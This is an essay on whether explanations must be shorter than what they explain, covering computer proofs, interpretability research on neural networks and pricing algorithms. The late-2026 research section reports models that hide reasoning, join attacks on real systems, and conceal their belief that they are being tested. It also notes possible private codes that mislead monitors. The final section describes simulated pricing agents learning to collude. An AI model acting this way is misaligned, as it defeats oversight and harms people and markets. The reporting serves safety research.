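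Someone who knows only which button to press or whom to ask doesn't understand much. This is a sensible way to assign credit for understanding, but it implies that a computer can greatly extend what people know about something while barely improving their understanding of it. Mathematics provides the clearest examples, because a proof can settle a question completely.

### The four-color theorem

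The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. It is easy to see why six are enough. We draw a dot for each region and join the dots of neighboring regions. Leonhard Euler's work on such graphs guarantees that at least one dot has five or fewer neighbors. We remove that dot, find another like it in what remains, and continue until none are left. Then we put the dots back in reverse order, coloring each as it returns. Each dot has at most five neighbors when it returns, so one of the six colors is always free.

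Getting down to four colors is much harder. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879. When a returning dot already had neighbors of all four colors, Kempe freed a color by swapping two colors along a chain of connected dots. This works if the dot has four neighbors. If it has five, it may need two swaps, which can interfere with each other. Percy Heawood discovered this flaw in 1890.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken filled the gap with a list of 1,482 arrangements of dots. Any smallest map that needed a fifth color would have to contain at least one of them, and a computer showed for each arrangement that four colors would be enough for such a map. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked in 1979 whether this was a proof in the traditional sense. As Beisbart reports, Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, which nobody could do here. According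 to Secco and Pereira (2017), the dispute turned to whether the computer's work was a proof at all or more like an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements, with a computer's help.

Teller's reply about certainty has held up well. Appel and Haken used 487 rules to show that their list was complete, and they checked this part by hand. According to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), apparently nobody has made a full independent check of it. People who doubt the original proof therefore have at least as much reason to worry about the part done by hand as about the part done by computer. A team published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements in 1997, and the computer scientist Georges Gonthier later used a program to check a complete formal proof of the theorem.

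Mathematicians became certain that the four-color theorem is true without finding an explanation that satisfied everyone. Long after the first proof, Robin Thomas wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that Carsten Thomassen, Mikkel Thorup and four colleagues posted another computer proof in March 2026. Their proof uses 8,202 arrangements, about 13 times as many as the 1997 proof.

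Mathematicians learned more from the longer proof. The 1997 proof came with a method that simplifies a map in one place at a time, so coloring *n* regions takes about *n*² steps. The new method simplifies many places at once and takes about *n* log *n* steps. For a million regions, leaving constant factors aside, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion. To find enough places that wouldn't interfere with one another, the team had to study flat areas, where every dot has six neighbors. Mathematicians had neglected these areas in earlier proofs. The team is now applying what it learned to maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. But Thomassen would still like a simpler explanation, and a proof that doesn't use a computer.

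Experts on the theorem understand all three things Wilkenfeld mentions. They know the strategy, can write the program, and remember what it found. But they lack a reason that covers all the arrangements together, as the argument for six colors covers every map. There may be no such reason, and each of the 8,202 arrangements may have to be checked.

### Two hundred terabytes

The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether every positive whole number could be colored red or blue without giving all three numbers in any such triple the same color. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A cluster with 800 processor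 cores solved the problem in about two days, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second group rebuilt the proof and checked it with a program they had formally verified. The program confirmed in 12 minutes that a million cases covered every possibility, then spent 2,608 days of computing time confirming that every case failed. The detailed version of the proof filled 389 terabytes, but the program never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, about one six-millionth of that. Neither a computer nor a person reading one page at a time has to hold a whole proof in memory to check it.

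The check still depends on a correct translation of the problem into logic. People can verify the translation themselves, since it only requires each triple to contain at least one red number and one blue one. Mathematicians can be certain of a result whose proof nobody has read if they have a short, readable statement of the problem and a trustworthy checker.

Whether the proof meets the length requirement depends on what it is compared with. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to color the first 7,825 numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. At 200 terabytes, the proof is tiny compared with a list of all those colorings but enormous compared with its answer, a single "no". An explanation can therefore be far shorter than what it covers and still be far too long for a human mind. The proof also doesn't show why valid colorings stop being possible at 7,825 rather than at some other number.

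In the four-color proofs, people devised the strategy and had a computer check the cases. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have an AI-generated, computer-checked proof but still no readable version. If an AI model finds the strategy as well as the details, people may begin with little more than the result, the third item on Wilkenfeld's list. They can learn the rest only if someone extracts ideas from the proof that a person can use elsewhere. The mathematician Ellen Gethner made a similar point about the new four-color proof, telling Quanta Magazine that people who build new machinery then find out which problems they can solve with it.

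### What people prefer

Psychologists have tested whether people prefer short explanations. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo reported four experiments that measured simplicity by the number of causes. Participants read about sick aliens with two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two separate diseases could cause one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. When they also learned how common the diseases were, they switched to the pair only when the probabilities gave disproportionately strong evidence for it.

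Preferring one cause to two is often reasonable. If each of the two diseases independently affected one alien in ten, only one in 100 would have both, so the single disease would be the better guess unless it affected fewer than one in 100. Lombrozo's participants erred by still favoring the single disease when having both of the others was more likely.

The result was different for everyday explanations. In *Evaluating everyday explanations* (2017), Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to judge the quality of answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and other websites. Simplicity didn't predict which answers people thought were good. They preferred answers that mentioned more causal mechanisms, possibly because several causes together make an outcome seem inevitable.

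The two results are compatible, because Lombrozo's participants chose between diagnoses that each accounted for both symptoms, whereas an answer on Reddit may leave much of its subject unexplained. Jonathan Lim and Daniel Oppenheimer suggested another way to reconcile such findings in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (2020). They found that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. This is roughly the opposite of the length requirement, under which an explanation is best when it is much simpler than what it explains.

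Craver would give these results no weight, because he holds that people accept many explanations they should reject and that a theory of good explanation doesn't have to fit their judgments. Lombrozo's experiments partly support him, since some participants preferred explanations that the evidence made less likely. The studies also counted causes or collected ratings of complexity rather than measuring length in bits.

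Psychology matters more for de Regt and Wilkenfeld, who define understanding partly by what people can do. But for them, too, the relevant evidence is about people's abilities, not which explanations they like. A relevant experiment would give people long and short explanations of the same thing, then test how well they answer questions that neither explanation covered.

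## Explaining large trained networks

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a guess at the next word. The fixed numbers in the calculation, called weights, come from training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the outputs. A large language model can have trillions of weights, and no person chose any of them.

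Anyone who has the weights can work out every step that leads to an output, change any number along the way and run the network again. But nobody can tell by reading the weights how a language model does most of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who knew every particle and force exactly and could move each atom at will, but might still not understand the weather. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights carry out.

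On Bedau's view, a record of every step that produced an output would be enough to explain it. Chaitin would accept only an explanation shorter than what it explains, and a theorem establishes what such an explanation of a network must lose.

### Why a much simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a network as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates *f*. The complexity of a function, K(*f*), is the length of the shortest program that computes it for every input. Rao proves that if K(*g*) is smaller than K(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, *f* and *g* differ on at least one input.

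If *g* is simpler than *f*, meaning K(*g*) < K(*f*), then the two must differ on at least one input. Suppose they agreed on every input. Then the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so K(*f*) could be no larger than K(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that *g* is simpler.

The proof is sound, but the theorem guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the network. An explanation of a network that sorts photographs could be right about every photograph anyone will ever take and wrong about one pattern of static. Rao also derives a minimum for the worst error, equal to the smallest gap between a correct output and any other output. For a network that answers yes or no, this again guarantees only one wrong answer. If the outputs can be any real number, there is no smallest gap and the minimum is zero. Rao concludes that no regulation can pursue unrestricted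 capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error together. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because for most purposes an error on one input in a trillion is negligible.

The theorem also doesn't determine how complex a particular network is. Rao shows that a network's complexity is at most about the space it takes to write down its weights and layout, but it could be far less. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining networks, gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games without any training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the starting number for its random choices determine all its weights. A short program can therefore reproduce AlphaZero exactly, and by Chaitin's standard that program is an excellent theory of it. But like the short program for Rule 30, it is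 slow to use. Someone who wanted to know why AlphaZero moved a bishop would have to repeat the whole training just to get the weights, and would still have to work out why those weights produced the move.

Rao's definition of an explanation is also narrow. It covers only functions that copy what a network does on every input, so the theorem doesn't apply to a description of the network's mechanism or a statement of what would have changed one output.

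Rao has a stronger result for functions without any pattern. Suppose a coin toss decides yes or no for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits. Rao's proof shows that, with near certainty, any explanation up to about 18 percent as long as the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, which is too strong, because storing 60 percent of the table and answering "no" to everything else gets about 80 percent right. The corrected result applies mainly to what trained networks have memorized. It has little bearing on their ability to do well on inputs they have never seen, which is what makes them useful.

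Most networks give similar outputs for similar inputs. Rao calculates how long an explanation of such a smooth function might be by dividing the range of each input into parts and recording one output for every resulting box. With ten parts per input, two inputs give 100 boxes and ten inputs give ten billion. This kind of explanation is very long, but Rao's lower limit grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it does not rule out much shorter ones. For example, a network that averages its ten inputs is smooth, and one line describes it completely.

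Many practical tools explain a network's behavior only near a particular input. Rao shows that these local explanations can be, on average, at least as accurate as global ones of the same length. If a network's score changes by at most 2 for each unit of change in its input, a single number describes the score to within 0.1 for everything within 0.05 of a given point. Rao claims that the length grows very slowly for larger regions too, but the proof uses a program that looks up the right value for each small part of the region, without counting the space needed to store those values. The argument therefore covers only regions small enough for one value to describe accurately. Such an explanation is short but gives little information. A rejected loan applicant who learns that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical scores still doesn't know what would have changed the decision, which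 Woodward thinks an explanation should supply.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated how much shorter an argument about a network becomes when one understands the network. They studied networks small enough to test on every possible input. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models, but they have only one layer and 8,320 weights. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences.

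The researchers took one network apart and found a simple method. The network gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention, and the share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. With the sequence 10, 20, 30, 31, the 31 gets about 77 percent of the attention, the 30 gets about 23 percent and the others get almost none. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares, so it answers 31. Measurements showed that the other 150 networks use the same method, although their weights differ. Kitcher would count this in the explanation's favor, since one pattern covers them all.

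"It outputs the largest number" is a very short explanation of what these networks do. As Rao's theorem requires, it is wrong somewhere, on about one sequence in 1,250. But it doesn't describe how they do it, and it gives no reason to trust them without testing. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some given figure. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate the guarantee, so here length means the work of deriving a result and not the size of a text. They tried 102 strategies, and three of them show the range:

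| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 0.702 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and uses no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof uses the fact that the network's calculation splits into three separate paths. It can therefore show that the network is right about 5, 12, 40, 9 by checking simpler sequences that combine 40 and 9 with only one of the other two numbers. The proof is called cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

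The sub-cubic proof also uses the attention pattern. Small numbers get so little attention that the proof can group together all those well below the largest and assume the most harmful one is present. This saves more work, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70 percent for networks that are almost always right.

Across the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were also tighter for networks that fit the simple attention pattern more exactly. Both findings support a link between understanding and brevity, at least in a toy task. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs gave them no new kind of insight, so most of the understanding came before the proofs and made them shorter.

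The proof takes two million operations, far fewer than the 140 trillion needed for a complete test of the network's behavior. But that is about 250 operations for every weight in the network, so the proof is much longer than the network.

### Errors without structure

The guarantees became weak because the simple description of the attention pattern isn't exact. Its strongest component is about 600 times as strong as the next, and what remains looks like noise. The network computes the pattern by multiplying several tables of numbers together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each table with a simpler version, each error was small. But a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

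The worst case can be far from the usual case when steps are random. Someone who takes 10,000 one-meter steps, each forward or backward at random, typically ends up about 100 meters from the start. A guarantee based only on the number and length of the steps has to allow for 10,000 meters. Adding up the actual steps would tighten the guarantee, but the proof was supposed to make that addition unnecessary.

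Gross and colleagues call this "structureless" error and suspect there is often no short reason why it doesn't build up across a network. It is a serious problem for larger networks, where small errors can pass through many layers.

ARC, which funded the study, concluded that provable guarantees won't work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a calculation are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its digits are zeros, but without any sign of a pattern, one tenth is the best guess. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, applied this method to the networks that find the largest number. The estimates came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did. But a heuristic explanation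 can be badly wrong if there is a connection nobody has noticed.

### Surprise accounting

If an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, we need another test of whether it explains anything. ARC's test measures how surprising a fact remains. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself (roughly, how many things in it happen to work out for no apparent reason) to the surprise of the fact given the explanation. Both are measured in bits, much as in a two-part description.

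ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. All eight feed both a top half and a bottom half, each built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of these 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. One explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE in three of the four possible cases. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output then has a probability of 0.75 and a surprise of log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, which makes 106.25 bits for all 256.

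The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one of the two halves has a NOT. At each of the seven later places, either both halves have one or neither does. Stating this takes 15 more bits, and the gain barely makes up for them. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this takes another seven bits and is enough to answer the question. "Not (*A* and *B*)" means the same as "not *A*, or not *B*", so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and one of the two must be true.

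| What the explanation has pointed out so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND is matched by an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then built the bottom half as its opposite. This involved about as many choices as the final explanation lists, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

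This resembles compression but differs from Chaitin's view. A program that ignores its input and prints TRUE reproduces the circuit's behavior perfectly and is about as short as a program can be, so by Chaitin's standard nothing is left to explain. ARC wants to know why these particular gates behave so simply, and an answer has to start from the gates. The 23-bit explanation is better even though it may well be longer than the shortest description of the behavior.

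ARC also accepts a bare table of facts as an explanation of a network that has memorized a list of unrelated facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. If the network has learned a rule, an explanation that uses the rule will usually have a lower total than the table.

### Whether every coincidence has a reason

Surprise accounting can rank explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be threes, few mathematicians would put it down to luck.

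ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) gives this idea a precise form. It concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always lead to different outputs. Suppose a circuit turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, and no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. With *n* = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none would is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

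Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always something to point to. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept. The length of this advice is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
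- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The second condition stops the program from accepting everything. If it required 100 percent instead of 99, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. With 99 percent, the program may occasionally be wrong, as a heuristic argument may.

This conjecture is about length, but it is much weaker than the length requirement. Checking a circuit case by case takes exponentially many steps in *n*, and the conjecture implies that the reason can always be far shorter than that. The reason could still be longer than the circuit, although ARC suspects that it never needs to be much longer. Even if the conjecture is true, a person might not be able to understand the reason. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks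 are explainable in its sense and change direction.

### Explanations as large as the network

ARC once considered a stronger hope, that explanations are smaller than the models they explain. GPT-3, an early language model, has 175 billion weights. If the hope were true, explaining why GPT-3 tends to use "happy" and "smile" together might take at most 175 billion numbers, far too many for a person but not for a computer search. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* rejects this hope using the Game of Life, whose rules fit in perhaps 200 bits. The reason for some regularity in how its cells behave might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation would then be longer than the rules, because the rules have consequences more complicated than the rules themselves.

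ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network, up to a constant factor, and as incomprehensible to a person. A computer program would use the explanation to estimate how the network behaves.

Suppose a network causes a disaster only when three unrelated conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁸, so a tester trying random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each chance separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs. The explanation saves most of the work, whether or not it is shorter than the network.

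ARC wants an estimator that, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as random testing that uses the same computing time. The estimator must base its estimates on the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs it is run on, the estimator must not extrapolate that result to other inputs unless the explanation supplies a reason.

An early version of this goal allowed an explanation that simply stated the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring a single explanation to help with many questions about the network, picked at random after the explanation is complete. This requirement serves part of the same purpose as the limit on length in Chaitin's theory. An explanation the size of the network has no room to list the answers to a vast number of questions, so it has to contain something from which the answers follow.

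Such an explanation would be far shorter than a table of the network's behavior, since a network with 1,000 bits of input has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. But it wouldn't be shorter than the network, and on Wilkenfeld's account it wouldn't give anyone any understanding. Woodward and Craver could both accept it as an explanation, since neither requires that a person be able to follow it.

ARC has so far had the most success with networks whose weights are random. Its method passes statistics such as averages and correlations from layer to layer, and it estimates the average output more efficiently than random testing. Trained networks are much harder because their weights have structure. In a later overview, ARC reports that it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind. It may be impossible to find the structure from the finished network alone. Most cryptographers believe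 that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and weights could in principle be scrambled too. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, while the structure is forming.

### Matching the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that people can use and that do more than predict the right outputs. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's, layer by layer. For example, Gross and colleagues' networks find the largest of four numbers. A description of them as comparing the numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, would predict their outputs very well. But it would be false, because the networks assign weights to all four numbers at once and copy the one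 with the largest weight.

The distinction is useful, and mechanists would recognize it. But a complete copy of the network is perfectly faithful by this definition, and it explains nothing to someone who already has the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by also asking for compression, as Wilkenfeld does, although they doubt that a compressed description, such as a zip file, always improves understanding.

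How much detail an explanation should keep depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a maximally precise account of a network would include a great deal of noise. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe requires more precision than steering its behavior a little. An account of one network may also leave out much of what matters about a product built around it, which might use several networks and outside tools. Groups of AI agents add further difficulties.

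Ayonrinde and Jaburi's whole approach rests on an assumption they call explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to a network's behavior, given enough time and good tools, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. The assumption could be false because a network may rely on concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of these with effort and good teaching, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be permanently beyond them. They offer no argument for either version, and they think the field would have to reconsider its aims if the weak one turned out to be false.

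ARC instead bets that explanations exist, without assuming that people will understand them. Both bets could be right, or ARC's could be right while large parts of every advanced network remain beyond human understanding, a possibility Craver's account allows.

### When any algorithm fits

Researchers who claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm need a way to test the claim. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, supplies one based on interventions. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by first finding the sum of the first two. The researcher picks out the part of the network that supposedly holds this partial sum and then does the following:

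1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. If the claim is right, the chosen part holds 3 in the first run and 9 in the second.
2. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the contents of that part with its contents from the second run.
3. Check the output. The algorithm predicts 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

If the network passes many swap tests like this, the algorithm describes the network's outputs and also correctly predicts what would happen if someone interfered with the calculation. Woodward asks that an explanation make such predictions.

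However, networks rarely keep a quantity in one place. A partial sum may be spread over thousands of numbers, so the researcher needs a mapping between the network's state and the algorithm's variables. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions almost any algorithm can pass the test for almost any network.

In most networks, each input produces its own pattern of numbers in the middle layers. An unrestricted mapping from these patterns to an algorithm's values can therefore work like a giant dictionary, using the pattern to identify the input and look up the value the algorithm would have at that point. When a researcher swaps two values, the mapping can supply a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computed anything like the algorithm's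 intermediate values, such as a partial sum.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, but an algorithm for it passed the test perfectly when the mapping was powerful enough.

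This problem differs from that of the long tables Woodward's account seemed to allow, because a table of what a lamp does at every switch setting is at least true of the lamp. Here, an explanation that is false of the network passes every test, and the length is hidden in the translation. A limit on complexity therefore seems necessary, even in an account of explanation that is about causes and doesn't mention brevity.

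The usual limit is to allow only linear mappings, which are essentially weighted sums. An untrained network will generally fail the test under this limit, but so will a network that carries out the algorithm and stores its variables in a more complicated way. One could instead count the mapping's length as part of the explanation, following the idea of minimum description length. This would rule out a mapping as long as the network's full table of behavior. It wouldn't settle how much translation the mapping may do in less extreme cases, and there is no generally accepted answer.

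The mapping between algorithm and network needs a limit on its complexity here. A long algorithm with a simple mapping could still be a faithful account of a complicated network, so this result supports a weaker claim than that an explanation must be shorter than the behavior it explains.

### What researchers were doing in late 2026

While these questions remained open, two of the best-known interpretability teams stopped treating the explanation of whole networks as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI go well.

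Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly been trying to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for partial accounts had grown. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less misbehavior. Anthropic's models had also taken part in incidents such as attacks on real computer systems, and investigators wanted to know what had driven those decisions.

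These questions are mostly about single events or one tendency of a model. An investigator who asks why a model attacked a system instead of stopping needs to know what made that difference, and can leave out how the model translates French. This is Craver and Kaplan's view of relevance, and it makes the task much smaller even if the whole network has no short description.

One newer tool uses compression directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a pattern of activity inside a network into ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't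 say so, and other methods supported the finding.

The results are impressive, but the training doesn't directly reward text that is true or readable, so in principle the two models could develop a private code that rebuilds the pattern well but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the text became more informative as training went on, which suggests this mostly didn't happen. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

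Other researchers have returned to studying single neurons, which doesn't require an account of the whole network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

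ARC still aims for a complete explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organization's returning executive director describes giving math problems to the language model GPT-5.6. Researchers can measure the share it solves, but nobody can predict that share by analyzing how the model works. The director thinks it very likely that every such fact has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50 percent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network was. The director sees about a 10 percent chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

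## Explaining economies run by AI systems

Economies run by AI systems barely exist yet. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion Stripe had processed over the same days a year earlier. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. Use of shopping agents is growing fast, however. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that one security company recorded a hundredfold increase in traffic from them.

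Programs that set prices or trade shares are older and much more common. Most of what researchers know about how AI systems affect one another comes from these programs, simulated markets, and experiments with groups of agents.

### Patterns without details

In his 1964 essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Hayek argued that economists can explain the principle on which an economy works and predict the general pattern it will show, but not the details. He compared economics to the theory of evolution, which can't predict which species will appear next but does rule some things out, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings.

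The economist Vilfredo Pareto calculated that predicting in detail how 100 people would trade 700 goods would require solving 70,699 equations, for the 70,000 quantities that people end up with and the 699 prices relative to one of the goods. He thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could collect the data. The equations are still useful, because economists can work out from their general form that capping rents below the market level will leave more people looking for apartments than there are apartments, whoever those people are.

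Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, separates two problems in Hayek's position. Nobody can gather enough data to fill in the model, and there is also a problem in the theoretical models themselves. Hayek often stressed the first, and said in a 1974 lecture that in economics the measurable data about the events to be explained are necessarily limited. That is less true of an economy of AI agents, since a computer can log every offer, instruction and calculation. If missing data were the only obstacle, such an economy should be easier to explain than a human one, but more data would not fix the problem in the models.

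### Must an explainer be more complex than what it explains?

Hayek had an earlier argument that doesn't depend on missing data. Hayek, in *The Sensory Order*, published in 1952, describes explaining as building a model in the brain. Someone who has the model can say which elements a result depends on and how it would change if they did, which is close to Woodward's view half a century later. Hayek then argues that the explainer must be more complex than the thing it explains:

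1. To model things, a brain or machine must be able to classify them.
2. If things can differ in *n* yes-or-no ways, each thing has *n* properties, but a classifier that tells all the possible things apart needs 2ⁿ different responses. With ten properties, it needs 1,024.
3. Hayek measures a thing's complexity by the first number and the classifier's by the second, so the classifier is always more complex.
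4. Nothing can therefore fully explain a thing as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

The third step wrongly compares two different kinds of number. A program that reads ten bits and prints the number they represent has 1,024 possible responses, yet it fits on one line. One of Hayek's own illustrations has the same weakness. He correctly points out that an adding machine whose display stops at 999,999,999 can perform too many different additions to display their number. But a person can work out with a pencil that there are exactly (10⁹)²/4, or 250 quadrillion, ways to add two different whole numbers without exceeding the display.

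Short programs are a more general counterexample. Rule 30 is specified by eight bits but generates a pattern that nobody can predict in detail, and a small universal computer can simulate a much more complex machine if it has enough memory and time. If complexity is measured by program length, an explainer can be simpler than the behavior it explains.

Part of Hayek's case still holds because a computer predicting particular prices needs enough memory to store who owns what and what they plan to do. A short rule doesn't reduce the amount of that data. Lewis (2017) notes that Hayek's most prominent argument against reducing psychology to physics was always computational, while his mature work on society relied on emergence. As a claim about computation, Hayek's case applies much more strongly to detailed prediction than to explanation of the principle.

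Hayek also thought that a complete account of the mind would need a picture of the world that contained a picture of itself, and so on forever. Computer scientists have since found that a program can contain and print its own full text without this regress. But no program can reliably announce the next move of an agent that reads the announcement and does the opposite. Traders can cause the same difficulty when they read forecasts and act on them.

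Hayek himself allowed for an exception. People who knew only the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do, much as they build calculators whose answers they don't know in advance. The machine would "explain" what its builders couldn't explain unaided. (The quotation marks are Hayek's.)

### Forcing an algorithm to cut its price

Nobody has a general theory of what several learning programs will do in a market, but researchers can run such a market on a computer and interfere with it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues did this with two simulated firms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their algorithms are primitive by the standards of 2026, which makes the experiment easier to follow.

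Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make. If the firms competed in the ordinary way, both would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each firm's algorithm picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every price in every situation it keeps an estimate of future profit, 3,375 numbers in all. After each period it revises one of them:

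new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate *α* was 0.15 and the weight on future profit *δ* was 0.95. Each algorithm chose prices at random at first, and later nearly always picked the price with the highest estimate. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

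In 1,000 sessions at these settings, they earned on average about 85 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The average was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

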